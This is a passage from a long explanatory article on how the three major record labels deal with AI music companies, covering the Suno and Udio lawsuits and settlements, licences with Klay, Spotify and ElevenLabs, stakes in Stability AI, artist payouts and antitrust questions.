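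Warner was a plaintiff in the same case until November 2025, so these arguments explain why the labels sued but not why only Warner settled.

Universal's and Sony's talks with Suno had reached an impasse by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News UMG Sony Suno Settlement Impasse April 2026* (2026), which cites a Digital Music News report that Universal and Suno disagreed over fees and equity. Neither label appears to have confirmed this, but it is plausible because a stake in Suno has become expensive to give away. At Suno's June 2026 valuation of $5.4 billion, 1% of the company is worth $54 million, more than two-thirds of Stability AI's Series B.

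Sony has used the lawsuit to ask for the terms of Warner's deal with Suno, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026* (2026). Those terms could help Sony show a court what a licence is worth, and would also be useful if it ever resumed negotiations.

Universal's decision probably depends partly on whether users can download the songs they generate. It licensed Udio, whose users can no longer do so, and is suing Suno, whose subscribers can. One of its complaints in court is that Suno's customers publish their songs on streaming services, where they compete for plays with real recordings. A monthly cap on downloads reduces that competition without ending it. Downloads don't explain Sony's position, because Sony is still suing both companies. But Sony has licensed Klay Vision, so it does not refuse to license AI music companies on principle.

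### Why did Warner sign?

Kyncl told his staff that licensing is the "most effective lever" Warner has for protecting its artists and songwriters, Axios reports. He also presented the Suno deal as a new kind of income, since Warner's artists will earn money when people make music with Suno, as well as when people listen to music.

Warner still sues AI companies. Kyncl wrote that litigation and legislation still matter, and in August 2026, the month Stability AI announced the labels' investment, Warner and Sony together sued Anthropic for what they called one of the largest "thefts of intellectual property in history". Warner seems to see lawsuits as a way to get a licence on good terms, and it decided that Suno's terms were good enough.

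Universal and Sony benefited from that deal without signing it, because in September Suno retired the models it had trained on their recordings. They also kept their right to claim damages for the training. But if Saylor decides that the training was fair use, Suno will have much less reason to pay them, while Warner will already have a contract. If he decides that it wasn't, they can probably demand more than Warner got.

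### Suno's answer

Suno publicly describes its relationship with the music industry as a partnership. Its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, called v6 "a blueprint for how AI and the music industry can strengthen one another". Brody said the purpose of the label deals was to build new products together, not to acquire training data.

Suno's lawyers accuse Universal and Sony of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over music. They have pleaded copyright misuse, a defence that can stop an owner from enforcing a copyright while the owner is using it to suppress competition. When the labels tried to add 61,026 recordings to the first case, Suno's lawyers called this the "standard playbook" of music rights holders, who they say list a few works, wait two years and then add many more to increase the damages.

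Suno still maintains that it never needed permission to train on music, although it now pays for some licences. Stability AI has taken much the same position, licensing music while defending its use of pictures as fair use. Universal and Sony may argue that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe show that a market for training licences exists, and that unlicensed copying deprives them of licence sales. They would have to persuade Judge Saylor not to follow the two California rulings of 2025, because both judges refused to count lost training fees as harm to the market.

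## What do the labels ask of the AI music services they back?

The major labels usually ask an AI music service to get a licence before it trains on their music, to let artists decide whether to take part, and to pay when people use the songs. They also want some control over where the generated tracks go. These conditions are clearest in the deals with Klay Vision and Spotify, which the labels made without suing first. Stability AI meets only some of them. It lets users take their tracks anywhere, and anyone can download three of its four current music models.

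### Klay's licences from all three majors

The musician Ary Attie founded Klay in 2021, and Universal announced a "strategic collaboration" with it in October 2024. Klay was still working in secret but promised "accurate attribution" and a product that would not compete with artists' catalogues on ordinary music services, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music enters into strategic partnership with AI music startup KLAY*. Universal then helped develop Klay's product and business model, according to Michael Nash.

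On 20 November 2025 Klay announced licences from all three majors. Each label and its publishing company signed separately, making six agreements that cover both masters and compositions. Klay calls its software a Large Music Model and says it is "trained entirely on licensed music", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*.

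Klay plans a subscription streaming service for what it calls "active listening", in which listeners can alter existing recordings, for instance by changing the mix or the style. The company has also developed a system to identify which recordings contributed to a result, so that it can pay their owners, according to *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup*. If a listener turns a folk song into reggae, Klay knows which folk recording they chose. But the reggae bass line comes from what the model learned from many other recordings, and Klay has not explained how it would divide the money among their owners.

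It is also unclear how much music the labels licensed. Reuters' *Major music labels strike licensing deals with AI streaming startup Klay* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that the labels licensed "their catalogs" and that Klay licensed "thousands of tracks" for training. The majors' catalogues contain millions of recordings, and Stability AI used about 806,000 from a single stock-music library, so either Klay trained on a small selection or "thousands" is imprecise.

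Klay pledged to give both artists and labels control over how it uses their work, according to the same report. But MusicRadar's *We're seeing the future of music take shape in real time* said it was unclear whether artists could opt out.

In October 2024 Klay expected to launch a product within months. In a September 2026 letter to staff, reported by Axios, Robert Kyncl still listed it among the partners whose services for fans were yet to come, and it does not appear to have launched since. Klay's licences show terms that all three majors will accept, but there is no evidence yet that listeners will pay for a service offered on those terms.

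### Spotify's covers and remixes

Spotify announced on 16 October 2025 that it would develop AI products with the three majors, Merlin and Believe. Spotify did not describe any actual product, and Complete Music Update's *Spotify promises "artist-first AI music products" as it announces alliance with majors* (2025) called the partnership "somewhat vague".

Spotify promised to follow four principles: make agreements in advance, let artists and rights holders choose whether to take part, pay and credit them, and build tools that don't replace human artistry. Rob Stringer, the chairman of Sony Music Group, called direct licensing before launch "the only appropriate way" to build such products, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to develop 'artist-first' AI music products in partnership with Sony, UMG*.

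The labels still had to grant the licences. In February 2026 Spotify's co-CEO, Gustav Söderström, told analysts that the technology for AI covers and remixes was "ready" but that "the absence of a rights framework" was holding it up. Universal was the first to license Spotify's tool, on 21 May, for both recordings and compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal to let fans create*. Merlin and the publisher Kobalt followed in August. Believe's October deal also covers artists who release their own music through its TuneCore service. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify's AI Remix Tool* (2026) reports that those artists must opt in and will earn royalties.

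Sony and Warner were still negotiating with Spotify on 30 October, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, Kyncl had named Spotify and Stability AI together in his letter as partners preparing services for fans. Warner reportedly had no licence with Spotify for the tool at that point, so the letter is weaker evidence that Warner has licensed music to Stability AI, and there are few other hints that it has.

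The tool will let paying subscribers make their own versions of songs, such as a dance version of a folk song. Any Spotify user will be able to play these versions. Spotify plans to launch the tool in the first quarter of 2027, perhaps unveiling it around the Grammy Awards on 7 February, and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription. The Financial Times' sources said neither the date nor the price was final.

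Spotify had 293 million paying subscribers in early 2026. If 1% of them bought the tool, an invented figure, it would have 2.93 million customers:

2.93 million × $4 × 12 months = about $141 million a year

2.93 million × $5 × 12 months = about $176 million a year

Spotify would presumably keep part of that.

Under the proposal, royalties from a remix would go to the artists behind the original song, and plays of the remix would count towards the original on Spotify's charts. Söderström said in September that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". The streaming pool is the money a service divides among rights holders, broadly according to plays.

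Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners play 100 million songs. A singer with one million plays earns $10,000 for her rights holders. If fans' remixes bring her another 200,000 plays at the expense of other people's songs, her rights holders get $12,000 and everyone else together gets $2,000 less. If her fans play the remixes instead of her originals, her rights holders still get $10,000. The extra plays therefore mostly move money between artists, and the monthly fee for the tool is the clearest source of new money.

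The Financial Times' other example was a remix that sounds like another singer covering the song. The reported plan pays the artist who made the original, but it is not clear what the singer whose voice the software imitates would get.

Artists will decide for themselves whether to join, even if their label has signed. Spotify and Universal have been meeting them individually, and one person familiar with the plans said current stars were harder to persuade than some veteran acts. Olivia Rodrigo, who is signed to Universal, told The Hollywood Reporter in October that she would never use AI in her music, though she was not discussing Spotify's tool. Söderström has pitched the tool as a new source of income for artists from the 1980s and 1990s.

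### Universal's deal with ElevenLabs

No AI music service seems to have obtained new licences from all three majors in 2026. Universal made another large deal on its own, announced on 10 September, with ElevenLabs, a company best known for AI voices. It was ElevenLabs' first agreement with a major label. The deal licenses a new platform where fans can make remixes, mashups and "personalized vocal experiences" with music from participating artists (Universal Music Group, 2026). The two companies will also develop audio products for artists and songwriters.

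ElevenLabs already has an app, ElevenMusic, that generates original songs, and it sells other businesses access to its music models. The companies said the new platform would be "distinct and offered separately" from both. Universal was therefore willing to license its artists' music to a company that also sells a general music generator, as long as that music went into a separate service.

### Which majors have signed with whom?

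The table shows publicly known arrangements for AI music in early December 2026. For Spotify, it covers only the covers-and-remixes tool.

| | Universal | Sony | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Partnership, October 2025; equity, August 2026 | Equity, August 2026 | Partnership, November 2025; equity, August 2026 |
| Klay | Licence, November 2025 | Licence, November 2025 | Licence, November 2025 |
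| Spotify | Licence, May 2026 | Negotiating, as of October 2026 | Negotiating, as of October 2026 |
| Udio | Settlement and licence, October 2025 | Live suits, filed June 2024 and July 2026 | Settlement and licence, November 2025 |
| Suno | Live suits, filed June 2024 and September 2026 | Live suits, filed June 2024 and September 2026 | Settlement and licence, November 2025 |

Klay is the only AI music service Sony has licensed. Sony is the most cautious of the three labels about licensing its music, but it could buy shares in Stability AI without licensing anything.

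### The conditions that recur

The majors' most consistent demand is that AI services get **permission to train** on their music. When Sony licensed Klay, Sony's digital chief, Dennis Kooker, said it wanted to work with companies that understand that "proper licenses are needed from rightsholders". Even Warner, the only major to have settled with both Suno and Udio, made Suno replace its old models.

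**Limits on output.** The terms for taking songs off the platform vary widely. AP's *Sony, Warner and Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* reports that Udio runs a walled garden and angered its users when it stopped them from downloading their songs. Suno's subscribers can still download songs, up to a monthly cap. Spotify and Universal described their project as covers and remixes "on the Spotify platform", and announced no way to export them.

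Universal's complaint about Suno is partly that AI songs compete with real recordings on streaming services. Spotify's tool also complicates that complaint, because all of Spotify's users, who numbered 761 million a month in early 2026, will be able to play the remixes alongside ordinary releases. But the original artist gets the royalties and the chart credit for these remixes, so Universal seems to object mainly to AI music on Spotify that earns money for somebody else.

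**Artists' consent.** Spotify, Udio and ElevenLabs all promise to let fans rework music only from artists who take part. According to CMS, Suno needs Warner's artists to opt in before it offers their voices, names, likenesses or compositions. These terms don't necessarily give artists a veto over training. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026), a law firm's commentary, distinguishes between what a developer may train on, what users may ask for (such as a living singer's voice) and what they may do with the result.

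The distinction matters if an artist withdraws consent. Spotify can remove a song from a remix tool, but a developer cannot easily remove one recording's influence from a finished model. *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency*, a 2026 Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers, predicts that developers will want blanket access to catalogues and artists will want consent that they can limit or revoke.

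**Attribution and payment.** *Record Labels Back AI-Music Startup* cites a Financial Times report that labels including Universal and Warner, in 2025 talks with AI companies, pushed for payment per play, as on a streaming service, instead of a lump sum. To pay this way, a service must track what people listen to and which recordings it came from. This is easier for remix tools because the user starts with a named song. A generator that starts from a typed description has no such song, so it needs something like Klay's attribution system or a simpler rule for sharing revenue.

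Universal may want to build some of these requirements into the services themselves. In April, Music Business Worldwide reported on patents linked to the company for obtaining artists' approval, splitting revenue automatically and adding digital watermarks. A watermark, an inaudible signal in the audio, could help a streaming service recognise an AI track that someone had taken out of a walled garden.

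### How well does Stability AI fit?

Stable Audio 3.0 comes closest to meeting the condition on training, because every source on Stability AI's list has a licence. But about 37% of the recordings came from Freesound under public licences that anyone can use, which are looser than the direct deals Stringer called for. The company also included music from the stock library AudioSparx unless the musicians opted out.

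Stability AI lets users own their tracks and put them on Spotify, the opposite of what Universal required of Udio. Anyone can also run its open models on their own computer. A walled garden works only if the operator can change the rules or shut off access, as Udio did when it ended downloads. Stability AI gave up that control over its open models when it published them.

This also makes payment per play impractical. When somebody generates a drum track on a laptop, Stability AI doesn't know that the track exists, let alone how often people play it. The company could count tracks made on its website or share subscription revenue, but neither would measure how the music is used afterwards. It also hasn't announced an attribution system like Klay's.

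The Financial Times named Stability AI among the companies that labels had asked to pay per play. If that is right, Universal or Warner may have discussed licensing music to Stability AI around the time of their 2025 partnerships with it, since a label that planned only to give feedback would have no plays to charge for. But the newspaper names several labels and AI companies together, so its account does not show which label asked Stability AI for what, and any talks about price may not have led to a licence.

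### Why might the labels accept these terms?

None of the three labels has publicly explained why it backs a company with such loose rules. The simplest explanation is that Stable Audio isn't known to use their music. A label normally imposes conditions through a licence or a lawsuit settlement. Universal could make Udio close its service because it had sued Udio and controlled music that Udio wanted. It has no comparable leverage over a model that Stability AI trained on stock music and Freesound recordings. The labels could have asked for restrictions on future models when they bought their shares, but nobody has announced any.

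The models also pose less of a threat than Suno does. They don't sing, so consent to imitate a voice isn't an issue. Their instrumentals can still take work from musicians, most obviously in background music for videos and playlists. This makes the stock libraries that supplied the training data more vulnerable than the owners of hit songs. The majors have some exposure too, because they also release ambient, classical and film music.

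Professional musicians need files they can use outside the service that generated them. Venable suggests that walled gardens may suit fan tools best, while professional work often requires downloads, separate editable parts and commercial warranties. Universal and Warner said their partnerships with Stability AI were meant to produce tools for artists, producers and songwriters. If a producer generates a string part for a Warner single, Warner has to be able to release the single on Spotify, which it couldn't do if the tool kept the strings inside its own website.

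Stability AI is aiming at this market. *Stability AI CEO* (Cheng, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, predicted in September that the company's AI tools would be essential to making all music within a year. That is an ambitious sales pitch, but it would make no sense if the tools' output could never leave the service.

Universal's deal with ElevenLabs set terms for the service that will use Universal artists' music, but not for ElevenLabs' existing products. The labels may likewise treat Stable Audio as Stability AI's own business and set conditions only for what they build together.

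This reasoning is weakest for the open models. The labels could sue anyone they found fine-tuning one on chart hits without permission, but neither they nor Stability AI could switch the model off. Refusing to invest would not have helped, because Stability AI had already released the models.

The labels would have much more reason to object if Stability AI trained a model on their recordings. They would probably refuse to let the company publish the model's weights, because they could not withdraw the weights if an artist left or a contract ended. But they would still need to let professionals export the results. The likely compromise is a model that runs only on Stability AI's servers. Paying professionals could download their results, and the labels would get a share of the subscription fees. Stability AI already keeps its largest music model off public download, so this would require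 little change to its business.

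## What could the labels and their artists gain from shares in Stability AI?

Sony, Warner and Universal will make money from their shares if Stability AI becomes more valuable, and as shareholders they may also learn from the inside how an AI music business works. None of them appears to have promised artists a part of the gains. The labels did share money with artists when they sold stock in Spotify, on terms that varied considerably between labels. But Stability AI is far smaller than Spotify, and a minority stake would make little difference to any of the three unless the company grew enormously.

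### What do shares add to a licence?

A label that owns shares in a company it licenses music to can profit from the company's growth as well as charge for the music, as Making Scene's *The Labels Aren’t Fighting AI. They’re Buying Into It* (2026), a commentary for independent musicians, points out.

AI music companies can gain value quickly. Suno's valuation rose from $2.45 billion to $5.4 billion in six months, according to *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). An investor who paid $24.5 million for 1% of Suno at the lower valuation would have held shares worth about $50 million on paper after the June 2026 round, allowing for the new shares Suno sold.

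Shareholders in private companies often get regular financial reports too. A label could learn from Stability AI's accounts what professionals pay for AI music tools and what the tools cost to run. That would help it price future licences for AI companies. Stability AI has not said what information the labels receive.

Shares may give the labels some influence over the product, though Universal and Warner could already influence it through their 2025 partnerships. Prem Akkaraju also seems keen to hear from musicians whether or not their label is an investor. At a conference in September, he called it "incomprehensible" to build creator tools without creators, Cheng reports. Sony has more influence to gain, because it has no announced partnership and buying shares may have been the easiest way to start a relationship.

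The labels might also want protection in case AI music takes listeners away from records. They would lose streaming income, but a stake in a successful AI company would rise in value and make up some of the loss. Universal's investors are nervous about streaming. The company's subscription growth slowed from 7.9% to 6.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and its shares then fell 25% in a morning, reducing its market value by about €8.8 billion, according to Euronext's *Universal Music shares shed quarter value streaming concerns*. Universal Music Group (2026) reported on 29 October that subscription growth had picked up again.

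As protection, however, the Stability AI stake is very small. Suppose Universal owned 2% of the company, an invented figure, and Stability AI became worth as much as Suno:

2% × $5.4 billion = $108 million

Universal took in $3.83 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $42 million a day, so the stake would be worth less than three days' revenue. It also might not rise in value if listeners gave up records for AI songs, because they would probably go to Suno, whose software generates vocals, before Stable Audio. Warner's licence with Suno is better protection, because Warner's income from it should grow with Suno's subscriptions.

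Universal also denies that AI music has cost it any market share so far. Ingham reports in *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the 'leakage' causing analyst discomfort* that Michael Nash told investors in April that Universal had its highest share since 2013 in the same year that AI uploads reached tens of thousands of tracks a day. Nash called this "empirical disproof" of a link. Yet Universal is arguing in a Boston court that Suno dilutes artists' royalties. Both could be true, since AI tracks could take plays from every record company without changing how the companies rank against each other, though Suno's lawyers might still use Nash's remark in their defense.

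### What reasons have the labels given?

None of the three labels appears to have publicly explained why it bought shares, and Stability AI quoted no label executive when it announced the round. Label executives have spoken instead about partnerships and licences. Sir Lucian Grainge, Universal's chief executive, told investors on 30 October 2025 that its AI partnerships would create "new and significant sources of future revenue", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has a new YouTube deal that includes guardrails around AI* (2025). Universal announced its alliance with Stability AI the same day. In a September 2026 letter to Warner's staff, Robert Kyncl made a similar case for income from people making music, and named Stability AI among the partners he expected to provide it.

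| Possible gain | Has a label said so? |
|---|---|
| New income from AI partnerships | Yes, Universal and Warner |
| Better tools for artists | Yes, Universal and Warner, about their partnerships |
| A rise in the value of the shares | No, inferred |
| Information about the AI music business | No, inferred |
| A say in Stability AI's products | No, inferred |
| Protection against lost streaming income | No, inferred |

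It is safe to infer that the labels hoped their shares would rise in value, since that is why most people buy shares. They may also have wanted protection, but this is much less certain because a small stake could offer little of it.

### What did the labels do with their Spotify shares?

The majors acquired shares in Spotify around its launch in 2008, when they were licensing their catalogues to the new service, and reportedly paid very little for them. The shares became extremely valuable. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal has sold a chunk of Spotify stock for around $467M* (2026) gives the sales:

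| | What it sold | Proceeds before tax and artists' share | Artists' unrecouped balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Half of its 5.7% stake, 2018 | $768 million | Disregarded |
| Warner | Its entire stake, August 2018 | $504 million | Not disregarded |
| Universal | Almost a sixth of its 3.1% stake, first half of 2026 | $467 million | Will be disregarded |

Whether a label disregarded unrecouped balances, shown in the last column, made a big difference to individual musicians. The unrecouped balance is the part of an artist's advance that the label has not yet recovered from royalties. A singer with an unrecouped balance of $50,000 and a $10,000 share of the Spotify money would get $10,000 in cash if her label disregarded the balance. Otherwise, the money would reduce her balance to $40,000 and she would get no cash.

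Warner credited 25% of its proceeds, or $126 million, to artists' accounts. Artists who had already paid back their advances could collect the money, while for many others it only reduced what they owed.

Universal's better terms date from November 2018, when Taylor Swift signed a contract with the company. She wrote on Instagram that the condition that mattered most to her was that Universal would share money from any sale of its Spotify shares with all its artists, regardless of any advances they had not yet earned back. Few musicians could have got that promise from a record company. Swift added that Universal had agreed to what it believed were "much better terms" than other major labels had paid.

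Universal kept all its Spotify shares for more than seven years after that. In April 2026 it announced that it would sell half of them, and TheWrap's *Universal Music Group to Sell Half of Its Spotify Stake* (2026) quotes its statement that "artists will share in the proceeds". Universal is putting its part of the money towards buying back its own shares.

Universal has not said what percentage its artists will get, only that payments will be "consistent with our royalty policies". The usual estimate is 28%. It comes from the investor Bill Ackman, who tried to buy Universal in 2026 and calculated what a sale of its whole Spotify stake would bring in. On that basis, artists would get about $131 million from the sales in the first half of the year. For the full half-stake, Ingham used prices in late April to divide the expected proceeds:

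| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Universal | $805 million |
| Artists | $405 million |
| Tax | $240 million |
| Total | $1.45 billion |

The estimate could be some way off, because Ackman was an outside bidder and Universal rejected his offer.

Shareholders may not welcome this generosity. On the April call, a Bank of America analyst asked Universal how much "leakage" there would be from tax and payments to artists. A label that promises artists a large share of its gains from Stability AI can expect a similar question.

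Universal also gained by waiting. Sony sold 2.85% of Spotify for $768 million, which valued the whole company at about $27 billion. By early August 2026 Spotify was worth $98.3 billion, so the same 2.85% would have been worth about $2.8 billion. Sony still had the other half of its stake when that sale ended, but Warner had sold all its shares.

### Have the labels promised to share gains from Stability AI?

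None of the three labels appears to have publicly promised to share money from selling its Stability AI shares with artists. Stability AI did not mention such a promise when it announced the investment, and Universal's promise to Swift covered only Spotify shares. However, Universal described sharing the Spotify money as consistent with its "approach to artist compensation", and artists could cite that statement if Universal sells its Stability AI shares at a profit.

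The labels could argue that this case differs from Spotify's. They received their Spotify shares while they were licensing artists' recordings to the company, so the artists' work helped them get the shares. Stability AI has announced no catalogue licence from the labels. A label that paid cash and supplied no recordings could say that it risked its own money and that its shareholders should get the reward. Artists would have a much stronger claim if a label turned out to have received some of its shares in return for a licence.

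Dividing the money among artists would also be harder. Ingham expects Universal to divide the Spotify money according to how often people have streamed each artist over 18 years. Stability AI has no comparable record, because its published training data includes nothing from the majors. A label could divide the money by artists' total royalties instead, but this would favour stars even if session musicians had done more to help develop the tools.

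The sums would probably be modest. If Universal sold the hypothetical $108 million stake and gave artists 28%, the artists would share about $30 million, compared with $405 million from half the Spotify stake. Artists have more to gain or lose from the terms of any future licence.

### Can Stability AI compete with Suno, ElevenLabs and Google?

Stability AI does not publish its revenue or the number of people who pay for Stable Audio. Its last known revenue was less than $5 million for the first quarter of 2024, before the present management arrived. In December 2024 Akkaraju said the company was growing at a "triple digit" rate, which means at least doubling. As an illustration, if revenue started at $20 million a year and doubled twice, it would have reached $80 million by 2026. That total would include the image and video models as well as music.

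Suno's revenue passed $300 million a year in early 2026. In September it had more than two million paying subscribers, according to Axios. The two figures fit together:

$300 million ÷ 2 million = $150 a year, or $12.50 a month

This falls between the prices of Suno's two subscriptions. Suno also has far more to spend. Its June funding round, which Tech Times' *Suno Raises $400 Million At A $5.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) calls its Series D, raised more than five times as much as Stability AI's Series B.

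ElevenLabs is a more direct rival for business customers, because it sells other companies access to its music models. Since September it has also had a licence from Universal for its planned fan platform. Universal therefore owns part of Stability AI while helping a competitor build products, including tools for artists and songwriters. That makes sense for a record company that doesn't know which AI company will succeed, but it means Stability AI cannot count on special treatment from its shareholders.

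Google can offer its Lyria music models alongside its other products without needing the models to make a profit. It also already does a lot of business with the labels through YouTube, which paid Warner about $1 billion in the year to September 2026, roughly 13 times the entire Series B. Stability AI would struggle to win a price war against a company of that size.

Stability AI has a better chance in professional studios, where its plugin, licensed sources and enterprise indemnity may be worth paying for. But professionals are a much smaller market than the general public, and many will want vocals, which Stable Audio cannot make.

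Stability AI says that licensed data isn't enough. When it launched Stable Audio 3.0 in May 2026, it wrote that "artist-centric AI will only win" if a licensed platform gives users a better experience than an unlicensed one. Music Business Worldwide quoted the line from the launch press release at the time. That release appears to be the original source, though Music Business Worldwide and The Next Web later attributed the line to the August funding release. As The Next Web observed, the company was conceding that unlicensed tools are already good enough for people to use.

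Stable Audio has not clearly passed this test. Stability AI's researchers did not compare it with Suno, Udio or ElevenLabs. The test also became less useful in September, when Suno, Stability AI's most popular rival, replaced its old models with v6. Whatever Universal and Sony say about how Suno trained v6, Suno can now advertise licences from a major label.

Akkaraju predicted at AI Creator Day, a conference at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 29 September 2026, that Stability AI's tools would be essential to all music within a year. Taken literally, the prediction will almost certainly be wrong, because a folk singer can record an album with a guitar and a microphone, and some stars refuse to use AI at all. Five weeks before the prediction, Stability AI's plugin was still a test version for Macs. More plausibly, many producers might use generative tools for sketches, sound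 effects and backing parts by September 2027, and some of those tools might come from Stability AI.

The labels do not have to expect success for the shares to be worth buying. If they invested at a valuation of $500 million, another invented figure, and Stability AI later matched Suno's $5.4 billion, their shares would be worth almost 11 times what they paid, ignoring any new shares issued in between. With about a one-in-eleven chance of that outcome, the investment would break even on average, even if the shares were otherwise worthless. If they invested at a valuation of $1 billion, the chance would have to be nearly one in five. The labels can also easily afford to lose the money.

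### What do musicians and songwriters object to?

The loudest complaint comes from the American Federation of Musicians, which represents musicians in the United States and Canada. In autumn 2026 it launched a campaign demanding consent, credit and compensation when labels license recordings to AI companies. Its president, Tino Gagliardi, said the labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry" while leaving out working musicians, according to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*. The union was due to resume talks on 3 November with the three majors and Disney's Hollywood Records over the collective agreement covering recording sessions.

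The Trichordist, a blog about artists' rights, argues that a copyright licence from a label may not be enough if an AI model can imitate a particular singer or guitarist. The label may own the copyright in a recording without owning the performer's right of publicity, which is the right to control commercial use of a person's identity.

The labels have said publicly that they will share the money and ask permission, as Warner says it will under its deal with Suno. But this wouldn't help a session bass player much, since they are usually neither the artist named on the record nor a writer of the song.

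Stability AI especially matters to session players because its models generate the instrumental parts they play for a living. The union may have no licence income to claim yet, but its members could still lose work to a tool that their employers partly own.

Helienne Lindvall, president of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, said in a 2026 speech published by The Trichordist that songwriters know almost nothing about the details of the majors' AI deals or whether they will benefit from them. Her organisation represents more than 30,000 composers through 57 associations. She said licensing should not be reserved for "those with the muscle to sue", since AI companies have trained on everybody's music and the most powerful owners supplied only a fraction of it. She also thinks opting out is practically impossible for a songwriter whose work involves several co-writers, publishers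 and labels.

Universal's Grainge said in general terms that Udio's new service would provide "further revenue opportunities for artists and songwriters and UMG", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call*. The Udio deals cover compositions as well as recordings, so songwriters should get something. Universal and Warner have not published the percentages, so Lindvall's complaint about secrecy still applies.

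Her point about exclusion is only partly right, because smaller companies have begun to get licensing deals without suing. Merlin and Kobalt have each signed with Udio and Spotify, though months after Universal reached its own deals with those companies. A musician without such a representative still has little chance of negotiating with an AI company.

None of this gives independent musicians a stake in the companies. Making a Scene asks why the majors can own part of an AI business while musicians are expected to haggle over a fee, though it does not argue that everyone whose track is in a dataset should receive shares. It advises musicians to seek recurring payments, limits on future use and reports on how their music was used, and not to sell permanent rights for one small cheque. It also warns that "licensed" does not mean "fair", as the musician Jerry Anders found when he lost his case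 over AudioSparx.

As far as is known, the labels have not publicly answered the question about equity. They could fairly say that they bought their shares and may lose the money, and that Stability AI chose its own investors. They would have more trouble explaining why independent musicians and labels had no chance to invest on the same terms.

Many musicians accept AI as a studio tool and object mainly to the mass release of generated songs. *Say No to Suno*, an open letter published in The Trichordist, praises "responsible AI" that helps people create, but warns that AI songs flooding streaming services will dilute human artists' royalties. Universal makes almost the same complaint about Suno in court. Stability AI is closer to the kind of company the letter welcomes, since it makes tools for musicians and uses licensed data. Yet it lets people release whatever they generate, so anyone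 could use its tools to fill a streaming service with background music.

### Is it a competition problem that all three majors own shares?

The labels' shared investment could become a competition problem if they used Stability AI to share secrets or act together. The best-known competition complaint against them in AI music comes from Suno, which accuses Universal and Sony of using their copyrights to extend an unlawful monopoly. That complaint concerns how they license and enforce their rights, not their shares in Stability AI.

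Competitors can lawfully own shares in the same company. In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts buyers who acquire shares solely as an investment and do not use them to reduce competition. Universal and Warner might find it harder than Sony to rely on that exemption, because they are also developing products with Stability AI. Separately, the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, whether or not they own anything together.

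The most obvious risk is that the labels could learn each other's confidential terms. Suppose Universal and Warner each negotiated a training licence with Stability AI. If Universal used its rights as a shareholder to learn Warner's price, it could ask for the same amount, and the two would no longer be competing on price. Companies normally prevent this by withholding sensitive contracts from investors who compete with each other. It also helps that the labels have no board seat, because directors usually see more than ordinary shareholders do.

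The labels could also favour Stability AI because they own shares in it. If all three agreed to license only Stability AI, or to charge its rivals more, those rivals could not get the music they need elsewhere, since the three labels control most of the popular recordings in the United States. Such an agreement would be much more serious than the share purchase. Axios wrote that the Suno and Udio settlements showed how much leverage labels have over AI start-ups, "especially when they band together". Suing together over similar infringements is generally lawful, but agreeing on whom to license, and at what price, may be unlawful.

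So far the labels have behaved more like competitors. Warner licensed Suno while Universal and Sony kept suing it, Universal signed with ElevenLabs on its own, and all three licensed Klay through separate contracts. They would be unlikely to license so many of Stability AI's rivals if they were trying to give it a monopoly.

US regulators may have had no automatic reason to review the investment. Buyers usually have to notify them in advance only about share purchases worth well over $100 million, and the whole Series B was smaller than that. Regulators can still investigate smaller purchases, and they have looked at the majors' shared businesses before. In the early 2000s the US Justice Department investigated MusicNet and Pressplay, two online music services that groups of major labels owned jointly, and closed the investigation in 2003 without taking action. The labels controlled those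 services and supplied their music, so regulators had much more reason for concern than they would with three apparently small stakes in a company that has announced no licence from any of the three labels.
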